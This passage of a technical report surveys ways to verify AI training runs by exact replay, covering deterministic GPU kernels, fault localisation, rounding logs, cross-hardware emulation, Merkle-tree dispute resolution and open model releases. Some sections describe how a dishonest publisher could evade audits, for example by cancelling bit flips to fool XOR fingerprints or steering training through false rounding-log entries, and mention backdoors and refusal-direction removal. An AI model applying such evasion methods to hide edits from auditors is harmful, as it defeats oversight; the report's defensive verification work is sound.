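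PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode, but it does not cover everything. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) repeated a language model's forward pass on NVIDIA's GH200 chip and got identical bits at only 30 per cent of text positions. The deterministic mode did not help, because the differences came from an attention kernel in a separate NVIDIA library. With that kernel switched off, every position matched, and generation was no slower. A verifier should therefore test repeatability directly instead of relying on a setting called deterministic.

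### Adding in a fixed order

The main overhead of exact training comes from replacing atomic additions, whose order varies between runs. Cores can instead store their partial totals separately. To add 100 numbers, five cores can each add 20, and one core then adds the five totals in a fixed order. This takes extra memory and an extra pass. Cores can also add to a shared total in a fixed order, which saves the memory but leaves some cores waiting. A third method is to repeat some calculations so that one core can do each whole sum. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a common version of attention's backward pass does this and needs 40 per cent more arithmetic as a result.

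For most operations in large-scale training, adding numbers in a fixed order causes little slowdown, because there are enough separate sums to keep every core busy without splitting any of them. The backward pass of attention is the exception. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied FlashAttention-3, whose deterministic mode makes the cores add their results one at a time. On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, this mode lowered the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9 per cent, so the pass took up to 61 per cent longer.

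Much of the delay comes from poor scheduling. In a text generator, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so some cores have far less work than others but still have to wait for their turn to add. Qiang and colleagues modelled this with $n$ cores and $m$ attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation). If each piece of work takes time $c$ to compute and $r$ to add, the existing schedule and the best possible one take about

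$$T_{\text{existing}} \approx mn(c+r) + (n-1)r, \qquad T_{\text{best}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m(n+1)(c+r)$$

With 4 cores, 10 heads, $c = 3$ and $r = 1$, these are 163 and 100 units of time. The better schedule still adds in a fixed order but arranges the work so that each core's turn comes when its result is ready.

Real kernels improved by at most a factor of 1.28, less than the model predicts, because signals between cores take time and a complicated schedule can use up a core's fastest memory. For a complete transformer block in language models such as Llama 3 8B, the improvement was 2 to 10 per cent.

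Integer addition avoids the waiting altogether, because integers give the same total in any order. Achanta (2026), in *FoldAttention*, rounds each core's contribution $g_c$ to an integer on a common scale $\alpha$, adds the integers and converts the total back:

$$\hat g_c = \text{round}(\alpha g_c), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_c \hat g_c$$

In the earlier example with three significant digits, the sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4 depended on the order. With $\alpha = 10$, the contributions become 1000, 4 and 4, which add up to 1008 in any order, or 100.8 after dividing by $\alpha$. The scale has to be fixed before the addition starts, so Achanta's kernel calculates an upper limit on the sum from the largest input values, then chooses a scale at which the total fits into a 32-bit integer.

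On an H100 GPU, FlashAttention-3 took 24 per cent longer in its deterministic mode than in its normal mode, and its successor took 19 per cent longer. In Achanta's kernel, returning to atomic additions for the main shared gradient would have saved only 1 per cent. With the kernel, the time for a full training step of a Llama model with 1 billion weights was within 0.5 per cent of the time with nondeterministic kernels. Three runs of 2,000 steps from scratch ended with identical weights, and their loss was in the same range as with other kernels. Achanta used a single GPU, so the tests did not cover summing gradients between GPUs.

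Adding in a fixed order can even be faster than using atomic additions. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) tested both approaches in an attention kernel for protein folding, also on one H100. In one configuration, atomic additions to the query gradient made the backward pass 4 to 22 per cent slower, because too many cores were writing to the same memory. In another, the best atomic version was 11 to 14 per cent faster. Better kernels might therefore reduce the slowdown that Xia and colleagues measured in ReplayAudit.

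Some developers have built exact repetition into much larger training systems. Zhou and colleagues cite Google's PaLM, a language model with up to 540 billion weights, whose training could resume from any checkpoint and produce identical bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic kernels designed to give matching bits in pretraining, later training and inference, with overhead it calls minimal. Both accounts come from the systems' developers, not from an outside verifier.

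### Finding the first difference in a production run

ByteDance built OpGuard to find errors, not tampering. In one training run on about a thousand GPUs, an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers spent five days changing settings and kernels without finding the cause, which was a race condition, an error whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. It corrupted a few rows of one gradient on a single GPU, and at the next step the loss differed from a correct run's by only 0.00001.

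OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run in three stages:

1. Run both programs for a few steps and identify operations that appear in each, such as attention or normalisation.
2. Repeat the training from a shared starting point, and record a 32-bit fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each operation.
3. Line up the two records, allowing for operations that one program combines or performs in a slightly different order, and report the first operation whose fingerprints differ.

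Everything before that operation matched, so engineers can look for the fault there or just before it. In the case above, the search took 15 minutes, and the faulty PyTorch kernel was seven years old. The times for using OpGuard are the engineers' own estimates.

Zhou and colleagues applied the system to 20 production faults and to jobs on up to 512 accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). The faults included race conditions, a change in network layout that altered the order of a sum, and chips that flipped a bit. Thirteen caused a difference in the first step, but three appeared only after more than 3,000 steps. A publisher who tests repeatability over a few hundred steps could therefore miss a fault that later makes an honest rerun fail.

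The researchers also tried replacing exact comparison with a tolerance. Without the determinism controls, they found the right operation in 10 of the 20 cases with a tolerance of 0.00001, and in 7 with a tolerance of 0.001. This is direct evidence from production training that even a small tolerance can hide a real change in the calculation.

The slowdown depends on how many operations OpGuard fingerprints. The ranges below cover jobs on 8 to 512 accelerators.

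| Operations checked | Running time compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Selected communication between accelerators | 1.00 to 1.01 times |
| All except a short list of trusted operations | 1.25 to 1.44 times |
| All | 1.78 to 1.94 times |

A verifier could use the same method to find where a publisher's record and a replay first disagree, but would need a different fingerprint. OpGuard combines a tensor's bits (a tensor is a block of numbers) with the XOR operation, which records whether each bit position contains an odd or even number of ones. An accidental error has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of leaving the fingerprint unchanged. A publisher, however, could flip the same bit in two 32-bit weights, and the changes would cancel. Swapping two rows would also leave the fingerprint unchanged. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 would detect such edits, though computing it at every operation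 would take longer.

### Inference that does not depend on other users

A verifier may also want to check that a deployed model gives the same answers as the released weights. Even when every kernel repeats exactly, a server can give different answers to the same prompt because it processes users' requests in batches of varying size.

Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a language model with 235 billion weights, and always took the most likely next token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which described the physicist Richard Feynman's birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

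The remedy is to make every kernel batch-invariant. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which reduced speed by about 20 per cent. Attention was harder because, when a model generates one token at a time, there is little work to share out. Kernels therefore normally split the sum over earlier tokens into pieces for several cores, and the number of pieces depends on how busy the GPU is. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece, so it always divides 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the GPU is.

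With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 on one GPU, the ordinary server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel cut this to 42.

Later systems try to recover more of the lost speed. *Detent* (2026) lets a server choose among several batch-invariant kernels using only information that does not depend on the batch, and claims nearly ordinary speed. It also describes LLM-42, which generates tokens with fast kernels, recalculates them in a fixed order and rolls back if they differ. TBIK fixes the order in which GPUs combine partial results, so the output stays the same when the model is split across a different number of GPUs. These methods are for text, and *Reproducible by Seed?* found no evaluated equivalent for image generators.

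### Matching the generator and the trainer

In reinforcement learning, repeating a training run exactly also requires repeating its inference exactly. A generator program produces answers with the current model, a reward rule scores them, and a trainer program updates the model to make the high-scoring answers more likely. If a rounding difference between two runs changes one token of an answer, the runs then train on different text.

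The generator and trainer usually use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This mismatch can destabilise training. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for it, the reward collapsed partway through. A standard statistical correction prevented the collapse, and so did making the generator and trainer agree bit for bit, without any correction.

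vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source version of this approach. vLLM is an inference program, and its developers worked with those of TorchTitan, a training program. They checked every kernel call in the forward pass, made both programs use the same operations, and wrote matching backward passes. In a 100-step test on school mathematics with Qwen3 1.7B, the model earned a higher reward than with mismatched kernels, but the run was 2.4 times slower. Generation and training took turns on a single machine. The two programs still have separate copies of the model code, and a small change to either copy could break the match.

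Even if the generator and trainer agree within one run, a second run may not repeat the first. Another open-source training program, verl, addresses that problem. In *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, Hu, Huang and colleagues use deterministic kernels and batch-invariant generation, and give each request a fixed seed and priority. Without the priorities, the server would handle requests in an order that depends on when they arrive.

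They give a typical throughput loss of 10 to 30 per cent, without naming a model or GPU. The loss can be much larger if a second model calculates the rewards, because that model must then process one request at a time. They recommend the feature for debugging and research but not for production training. Some GPU operations have no deterministic version, and for these the program only prints a warning.

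The verl feature also does not support agents that use tools over several turns. Tool calls take varying amounts of time from run to run, so requests reach the server in a different order. If a publisher recorded all the generated answers and tool results, a verifier could replay the weight updates without generating the text again, but would have to check separately that the recorded answers came from the model.

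The test included with verl compares reward curves from two five-step runs. A verifier should also compare hashes of the weights, because models with slightly different weights can earn the same rewards.

### What remains hard

OpGuard found 21 machines that silently produced wrong numbers after passing the manufacturers' health checks. If such a machine takes part in an unedited run, a correct replay will not match. Repeating the step on several healthy machines would show that the publisher's result was wrong, but not whether a fault or an edit had caused it. A replay on fewer machines may also fail to reproduce a fault. One fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine. Publishers can protect themselves by replaying segments during training and, after a mismatch, restarting from the last checkpoint that matched.

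**A different number of machines.** Adding or removing GPUs changes how the system divides its sums. When a run divides individual matrices among GPUs, OpGuard can remove this effect by making each GPU do the whole calculation. This mode gives up the savings from dividing the work, and it reproduces the arithmetic of an undivided model, so a verifier could not use it to match a release trained in the ordinary way. In principle, one GPU could do the work of several in turn and add the results in the original order, but the replay would take longer.

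The vLLM developers' reinforcement learning test alternated between generation and training, but they acknowledge that large projects usually don't. In an asynchronous system, the generator keeps producing answers while the trainer updates the weights, so timing determines which version of the model produces each answer. A replay would need a record of the version used for each answer and the order in which the trainer used the answers.

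A list of software version numbers is of little use for repeating an old run once the files are no longer available. The publisher would have to archive the complete environment, including drivers and compiled kernels. The verifier would also need GPUs that can run it. Once those are gone, the remaining option is to emulate the original chip's arithmetic on another chip.

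## Reproducing a run exactly on different hardware

A run that repeats exactly on one type of GPU may produce different bits on another, because each type splits up and rounds sums differently. A publisher and a verifier with different chips can obtain identical weights if the publisher records how its results were rounded, if both use software that does the same arithmetic on every chip, or if the verifier imitates the publisher's chip.

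### Recording how results rounded

Srivastava and colleagues have both parties calculate in 64-bit floating point and round to 32 bits after each layer, in the forward and backward passes. The rounding usually removes the differences between GPUs, but not when two results fall on opposite sides of the midpoint between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. One such case can make the runs diverge, and rounding alone did not prevent divergence in their experiments.

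The publisher therefore logs rounding directions, which the verifier uses to correct its own results. This example rounds to whole numbers:

| Publisher's value | Verifier's value | Rounded separately | Log entry | Verifier's final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4999 | 2.5001 | 2 and 3 | Down | 2 |
| 2.9999 | 3.0001 | 3 and 3 | Ignore | 3 |

In the second row, the publisher reaches 3 by rounding up and the verifier reaches it by rounding down. An entry of "up" would wrongly make the verifier round up to 4. To prevent this, the publisher logs a direction only if its value is further than a threshold from the nearest 32-bit number. The best threshold was about 0.3 of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers for a convolution, whose long sums differ most between GPUs, and almost 0.5 for normalisation.

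The tests used NVIDIA A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned GPT-2, with 117 million weights, on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. With the log, the final weights were identical for every pairing of GPUs. The prototype multiplied training time by 1.2 to 1.4 for the publisher and 1.3 to 1.7 for the verifier.

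The main drawback is storage, because the log has an entry for every number a layer outputs. An entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte. After compression, the log for one training step took up 96 megabytes for ResNet-50 and 20 megabytes for GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues compare the GPT-2 figure with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step, as Proof-of-Learning would require. For ResNet-50, however, the log is no smaller than a checkpoint, because the weights take up only about 92 megabytes. Over the roughly 78,000 steps of the ResNet-50 run, the log would fill about 7.5 terabytes.

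Almost all of the log is unnecessary. For ResNet-50, the verifier needed about 25 entries out of 456 million at each step. Coarser rounding reduced the average number of corrections to zero and hardly changed the loss. But a single uncorrected result could still break the match, so an average of zero does not justify discarding the log.

A dishonest publisher might try to steer training through the log. If it knows the verifier's GPU, it can find $n$ results that the two chips would round differently and choose how to round each one, which gives it $2^n$ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the publisher would have little ability to insert a specific backdoor this way, because all of those models come from the declared data and settings, and few results are close enough to a midpoint to round either way. Still, 25 choices per step add up to about 2 million over the ResNet-50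 run. Finding a useful combination looks infeasible because the publisher would have to predict how each choice affects the rest of training, but Srivastava and colleagues leave the question open.

The argument also assumes that the verifier copies an entry only when its own value is close to a midpoint. But the published correction rule uses only the logged direction and the direction in which the verifier's value rounded. A false entry could therefore also change values that are not close to a midpoint, each by one 32-bit step. A verifier that knows how much results can differ between two GPUs could reject such entries.

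### Finding the first disputed step

Once honest runs match exactly, two parties who disagree can find the source of the disagreement without sending each other every checkpoint. Each party hashes its checkpoints, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This last hash is the root of a Merkle tree, and it changes if any checkpoint changes.

If the two roots differ, the parties search for the first difference:

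1. Compare the hashes that cover the first half of the run. If they differ, continue in the first half, and otherwise in the second.
2. Keep halving until only two neighbouring checkpoints remain, of which the earlier matches and the later does not.
3. Ask a judge to load the earlier checkpoint, repeat the steps up to the later one, and compare hashes.

For a million checkpoints, the search takes 20 comparisons. The judge needs only enough computing power for one interval, but the auditor has to repeat the whole run to build its own tree. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the client can hire several auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. A publisher that doesn't reveal a requested hash in time fails the audit. The publisher must also show the auditors its weights and data.

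*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) removes the need to trust any particular auditor. The client gives the same job to several providers, and a referee, who can be the client, settles any disagreement. The referee will accept an honest provider's result if there is at least one such provider, but will accept a false result if all of them are dishonest. The client therefore needs providers that are unlikely to collude or share a fault, and has to pay for at least two full runs.

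Hashing a large model at every step takes time, about 15 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion weights on a laptop chip. In Verde, the providers save only a few checkpoints at first. After a disagreement, they repeat the disputed interval and save checkpoints closer together, until they reach a single step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat at most

$$\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20^2} + \frac{1}{20^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{19} \approx 5.3\%$$

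of the run. With 100 checkpoints they repeat about 1 per cent, but the storage for the 8-billion-weight model grows from hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The search then continues inside the disputed step. Each provider lists every operation in the step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. If the operation differs, the referee checks it against the declared model. If an input differs, the referee asks for proof that it came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation. The referee needs to recompute only if an output differs, and then only that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

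This procedure can expose a weight edit of any size. If a publisher alters a weight between two steps, the altered value is an input that does not belong to the agreed checkpoint, and an honest party can show this with a few hashes.

### Doing the same arithmetic on every chip

Verde works only if honest providers produce identical bits, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of every floating-point operation. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps lets the GPU compute different sums in parallel but adds the products within each sum one after another. Arun and colleagues believe RepDL, which Microsoft released in 2023, was the first open-source library to fix the order in this way. RepOps extends the method to training and running current language models.

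The slowdown depends on the GPU and the size of the matrices. Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67 per cent longer than with ordinary PyTorch on an A100 GPU, and 374 per cent longer on the less powerful T4. The slowdown is greatest for small matrices because they have fewer separate sums to share among the cores.

RepOps needs no rounding log, which Arun and colleagues point out depends on differences between GPUs always staying within the log's extra digits, something nobody has guaranteed. RepOps instead assumes that every chip follows the same standard for basic arithmetic. The matrix units that make 16-bit training fast do not all round floating-point sums the same way, so the first version of RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers, and only one GPU at a time. Its measured slowdowns compare 32-bit training with 32-bit training, so they understate what a publisher would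 lose by giving up ordinary 16-bit training.

### Imitating the publisher's chip

The verifier can instead do the extra work and let the publisher train at full speed. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the arithmetic of NVIDIA GPUs' matrix units on an ordinary CPU.

They first had to find the order in which each unit adds its products. To test this, they set one group of products to very large values that sum to zero, and the rest to very small values. If the unit adds the group separately, the large values cancel and the small ones remain in the sum, but if it adds a small value to the large ones before they cancel, the small value is lost to rounding. They repeat the test for every possible group of the 16 products and work out the order from the groups that cancel without losing any small values. Further tests identify the number of digits kept, the rounding rule,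 the points at which the unit normalises its result, and how it treats numbers very close to zero.

The resulting simulator matched the GPUs in every test. The tests covered three NVIDIA architectures (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace), three number formats (FP16, BF16 and FP8), and matrices as large as 4,096 by 4,096. The verifier needs to know which GPU the publisher used, but the publisher does not have to slow down or keep a rounding log.

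Reproducing a training step takes more than emulating its matrix products. The publisher's kernels must add numbers in an order that the verifier can repeat, so they cannot use atomic additions. Cankaya also found in inference tests that exponentials, reciprocals and square roots give different results on different NVIDIA architectures, so a complete emulator must emulate those functions too. Badash and colleagues point to existing software that reproduces such functions on a CPU.

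Emulation is also too slow for repeating a whole run. An H100 GPU can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak. If a CPU could emulate 10 billion operations a second, it would need about 28 hours to repeat one second of the GPU's peak work. Emulation is better suited to a referee who recomputes a single disputed operation.

### Open-1B, a pretraining run built for auditing

In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) applied fixed-order arithmetic to a complete pretraining run. They work at Gensyn, which also developed Verde and RepOps. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100 GPUs. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days.

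Gensyn released the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and an audit program. It also published hashes of the batch, weights, gradients and optimiser state for every step. An auditor can replay steps on an NVIDIA GPU, an x86 or Arm processor, or an Apple computer, and should get the same bits on each.

To support so many chips, RepOps had to remove other differences between them besides the order of sums. Compilers for different chips differ in when they fuse a multiplication with an addition, so RepOps never fuses them. Apple GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps does this on every chip. Random numbers depend only on the seed and their position in the sequence, and the order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

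One machine can therefore do the work of the whole cluster in turn. To replay a step, it

1. calculates the gradient for each of the 48 GPUs' shares of the batch, one share at a time
2. adds the gradients of the eight GPUs in each server in a fixed order
3. combines the totals from the six servers in the same pairs as the cluster did, (1+2)+(3+4) and then (5+6)
4. updates the weights and compares the hashes.

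Most of the large matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers, whose sums do not depend on the order of addition. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so the longest sum, over a layer's 5,632 inputs, stays below 93 million and fits easily in a 32-bit integer. The matrix units can then run at full speed without rounding differences between chips. Other parts of the model, including normalisation and the output layer, still use floating-point numbers.

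Even so, the run was much slower than ordinary training. The table gives training speed in tokens per second, without hashing.

| GPUs | PyTorch, BF16 | RepOps, BF16 | RepOps, 8-bit integers | PyTorch's advantage over 8-bit RepOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 48 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

Hashing added about 6 seconds to every step and cut the speed on 48 GPUs to 169,400 tokens per second, so PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast as the system that produced the release. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all this delay by computing the hashes on the GPU.

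The slowdown limited how much training Gensyn could do. Donaghy and colleagues compare the resulting model with OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size.

| | Open-1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 400 billion | 4 trillion |
| Average of 10 benchmarks | 25.4 | 31.9 |
| OLMES, a standard set of 10 tasks | 50.1 | 61.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 48.6 | 67.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 30.0 | 50.1 |

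They attribute the gap to the smaller number of tokens, but integer arithmetic may also have contributed. When they trained the same design on the same data with PyTorch in BF16, its final loss differed from Open-1B's by about 0.2. If Open-1B, the integer model, had the higher loss, its perplexity was about 22 per cent higher than the BF16 model's.

Donaghy and colleagues report no replay by anyone outside Gensyn, and no independent replay appears to have been published. The closest thing to one came from Gensyn's own restarts. The run stopped several times, and whenever Gensyn restarted it from a checkpoint, the hashes of the repeated steps could be compared with the earlier ones. Those steps were repeated on the same cluster, so the comparisons are not evidence about other hardware.

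The plan is for many volunteers to check a few steps each. Based on the speed measured on eight GPUs, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step, 25 hours for the 100 steps between two checkpoints, and 2.4 years for the whole run. Laptops would take far longer. The run has 810 such segments. If volunteers picked segments at random, covering them all would take about 5,900 replays on average, while a shared list of unchecked segments could reduce that to 810. At least one honest volunteer must check each segment, because others could report a match without running anything.

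Donaghy and colleagues say that the run's final hash proves that Gensyn trained the model as declared. The hash alone only prevents Gensyn from changing its record later. The proof also depends on people replaying the steps with RepOps, a library that Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If RepOps contained a flaw, deliberate or not, the training run and the audit would both reproduce it and still agree. To rule this out, an auditor has to inspect the library or write an independent version that produces the same bits.

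### Proofs instead of reruns

A cryptographic proof would let a verifier check training without repeating it. The publisher commits to its data and weights, typically by publishing short fingerprints of them, then produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy a stated calculation. Checking the proof takes much less work than doing the calculation, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the numbers.

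A proof of one training step shows that the declared procedure, applied to the committed weights, other training state and data, gives the next committed state. On its own, it does not show where the starting weights came from. If the publisher supplies a linked proof for every step from the declared initial weights to the released file, the verifier knows that every step followed the declared procedure, without needing an honest auditor or access to the data. The proofs would rule out an undeclared weight edit, but not a backdoor that comes from the declared data.

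A proof about only the final checkpoint certifies much less. It could show that the committed weights reach a certain accuracy or produced a particular answer. Both can be true of an edited model, because the proof does not cover how the publisher obtained the weights.

Srivastava and colleagues note that proof systems replace some functions with approximations, which can harm a model's performance. The publisher would have to train with those same approximations, because an ordinary GPU run uses slightly different arithmetic and would produce different weights.

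Proofs of training are still extremely slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one step of a simplified image classifier with 10 million weights and a batch of 16 images. Their own method took 6 seconds for a similar step. At 22 minutes a step, proving every step of one pass through CIFAR-10 in sequence would take about 48 days. Arun and colleagues give about 15 minutes for the 2024 system and estimate that proofs in general take at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself.

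Proofs of inference have since come to require much less computation. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic and its partners can use FlashProve to prove that a particular language model produced a particular reply. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens a second. A proof for 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in about 17 seconds. Per GPU, generating replies with proofs took about 72 times as much work as generating them normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

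FlashProve certifies which weights produced a reply, so its proof covers only the final checkpoint. Extending it to training would be much harder. The prover takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, which it needs to do only once because they do not change during inference. In training they change at every step, and a proof would also have to cover the backward pass and the optimiser.

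## What open model releases let a verifier rerun

A verifier needs more than the finished weights to repeat any part of a training run. Most freely downloadable models come with little else, but a few developers also publish their data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and usually call such models fully open.

### What each check needs

| Item | Full rerun | Segment replay with a tolerance | Exact segment replay |
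|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data in the original order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seed or initial weights | Yes | First segment only | First segment only |
| Weights at both ends of the segment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Optimiser state, random-number state, data position | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software environment and hardware layout | No | No | Yes |

A replay has to load the optimiser state, which a full rerun builds up from the first step. The last row is easy to neglect. None of the 198 quantized repositories described earlier recorded its full build environment, even though quantization is far simpler than training.

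### The main releases

The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, come with a script that rebuilds the contents of every training batch. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They also retrained the last 7 or 21 per cent of some runs on text with altered pronouns, so they could evidently repeat part of a run with their own files.

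*LLM360* (2023) sets out a more complete standard and applies it to two models. Its checkpoints include the optimiser state, and it matches pieces of the training data to more than 360 points in training. *LLM360 K2* (2025) lists the exact data sequence for each checkpoint of a later model with 65 billion weights.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3, part of its OLMo family, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights. The release includes the actual training tokens, the code, the logs and all intermediate checkpoints (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists some Olmo 3 pretraining checkpoints that are only 1,000 steps apart. Marin, a Stanford project, trained a 32-billion-weight model in public, and its retrospective describes what went wrong.

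Several developers published fully open models in 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) continues a project that began at EPFL and ETH Zurich with *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a model trained entirely on AMD chips. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small models as a successor to Pythia.

The largest of these releases is K2 Horizon, six models with up to 375 billion weights from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The day after its launch in September, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data were still missing. By November, Xing (2026) listed the pretraining data in *K2-Horizon* as available. A verifier therefore has to check what a developer has uploaded.

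| Release | Checkpoint spacing | Optimiser state | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1,000 steps, closer at the start | Unconfirmed | A script rebuilds each batch |
| LLM360 (2023) | Over 360 points in training | Included | Data matched to checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 | As little as 1,000 steps | Unconfirmed | Training tokens and code released |
| Marin 32B | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Set by a formula, which changed at step 160,000 |
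| Apertus 1.5 | One per stage after pretraining | Unconfirmed | Dataset versions recorded |
| Instella-MoE | At least one per stage | Unconfirmed | Data mixtures and code released |
| Olmicro | Mostly 1,000 steps | Unconfirmed, though Ai2 says runs can resume | Data and code released |
| K2 Horizon | Every stage, spacing unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Data and code released |

A verifier should inspect the files for any entry marked "unconfirmed" in the table before planning a replay. A data mixture gives only the proportion of data from each source, which isn't enough to rebuild the batches. If a release has only one checkpoint per stage, the shortest segment a verifier can check is a whole stage, and rounding differences can grow throughout it. Open-1B, described earlier, is unusual because Gensyn designed the entire run for exact replay.

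### A replay that stops at the optimiser state

Ai2's original OLMo-7B, released in February 2024, looks well suited to segment replay. An older version of Ai2's instructions lists four files for each checkpoint: the settings, the weights, the optimiser state and the training state. A user could give the training program a checkpoint's address and resume training from that checkpoint.

A verifier can compare two neighbouring OLMo checkpoints using the weights that Ai2 offers in a standard format for running the model. Rerunning the training between them also requires the optimiser state. A year after the release, a GitHub user reported that the listed addresses did not lead to the optimiser files, or to the weights in the format that the training program reads (rahuln, 2025, *Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)*). Ai2 may have supplied them later, but a verifier who relied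 on those addresses could not have loaded the files needed for the rerun.

Starting with a blank optimiser is a poor substitute. If $m$ and $v$ are the Adam optimiser's running averages of a weight's gradient $g$ and of its square, each step moves the weight, leaving out a small constant, by

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

where the hats mark a correction for averages that have only just started. On the first step after a blank start, $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so every weight moves by the full learning rate $\eta$. In a run already under way, gradients from different batches partly cancel. If $\hat m$ is 0.0002 and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 0.001, the weight moves by only a fifth of $\eta$.

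At a learning rate of 0.0003, the peak for Olmo 3 7B, starting with blank optimizer averages would move weights of typical size 0.02 by 1.5 per cent in one step. Removing a refusal direction changes a matrix by a similar amount, about 1.6 per cent by the rough estimate made earlier. The verifier could start from an earlier checkpoint and let the averages settle, but by then the weights would have moved off the published path.

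Releases probably leave this state out because it takes up so much storage. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) finds that it makes up most of a checkpoint. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes when only the weights are stored, in 16 bits. Storing the weights and the two averages in 32 bits takes 84 gigabytes. Olmo 3 7B had about 1,414,000 pretraining steps, so saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would take about 119 terabytes instead of 20.

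A verifier who obtained the missing OLMo-7B files would still need the old software. Ai2's *OLMo* repository now carries a notice that it is out of date and inactive. For newer models, Ai2's *All-in-one for researchers* points to public versions of the official training scripts. The originals run only with access to Ai2's internal job system. In October 2026, Ai2 introduced a redesigned training program, so anyone replaying Olmo 3 should keep a copy of the older program.

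The newer software can also load a checkpoint onto a different number of GPUs, according to Ai2's *distributed.checkpoint* documentation. This helps a verifier with a small cluster, but the replay would then need a tolerance for numerical differences from the original run.

### Rebuilding the order of the data

A published data order can be wrong. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), a study of how language models memorise text, leaves out the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights because its checkpoints may not match its data order. If they don't match, a replay from those files would train on the wrong examples and fail. The verifier could not tell from the failure alone whether the publisher had edited the weights or made a mistake in its records.

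Some training programs calculate the order from a formula instead of storing it. For most of its run, Marin used

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $x$ is a position in the training order and $p(x)$ is the item to use there. The formula selects every item exactly once if $a$ and $N$ have no common factor. With $N = 10$, $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the order is 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9. The verifier needs only the constants and the step number to find its place in the data.

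This shuffle takes little compute but can mix documents poorly. With $a = 1$, the order would be 2, 3, 4 and so on, leaving neighbouring documents together. Marin saw the training loss shift near step 190,000 although the data mixture had not changed, and suspected that the formula was producing batches of related text. It switched to a stronger shuffle that is just as easy to repeat.

MaxText, another training program, can read Ai2's data and chooses examples in a similar way. In MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, the example at a given step depends only on the seed, the step number and the share of the data assigned to the machine. This makes MaxText runs easy to resume, but a verifier of Olmo 3 has to reproduce the order Ai2's program used.

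### Changes during the run

A single settings file rarely describes a long run. Marin's retrospective records many changes to its 32-billion-weight model:

| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| 18,500 | Four groups of TPU chips reduced to three, and the batch cut from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences |
| 21,010 | Moved to another generation of TPU, with the original batch size |
| About 56,400 | Limit on gradient size lowered from 1.0 to 0.2 |
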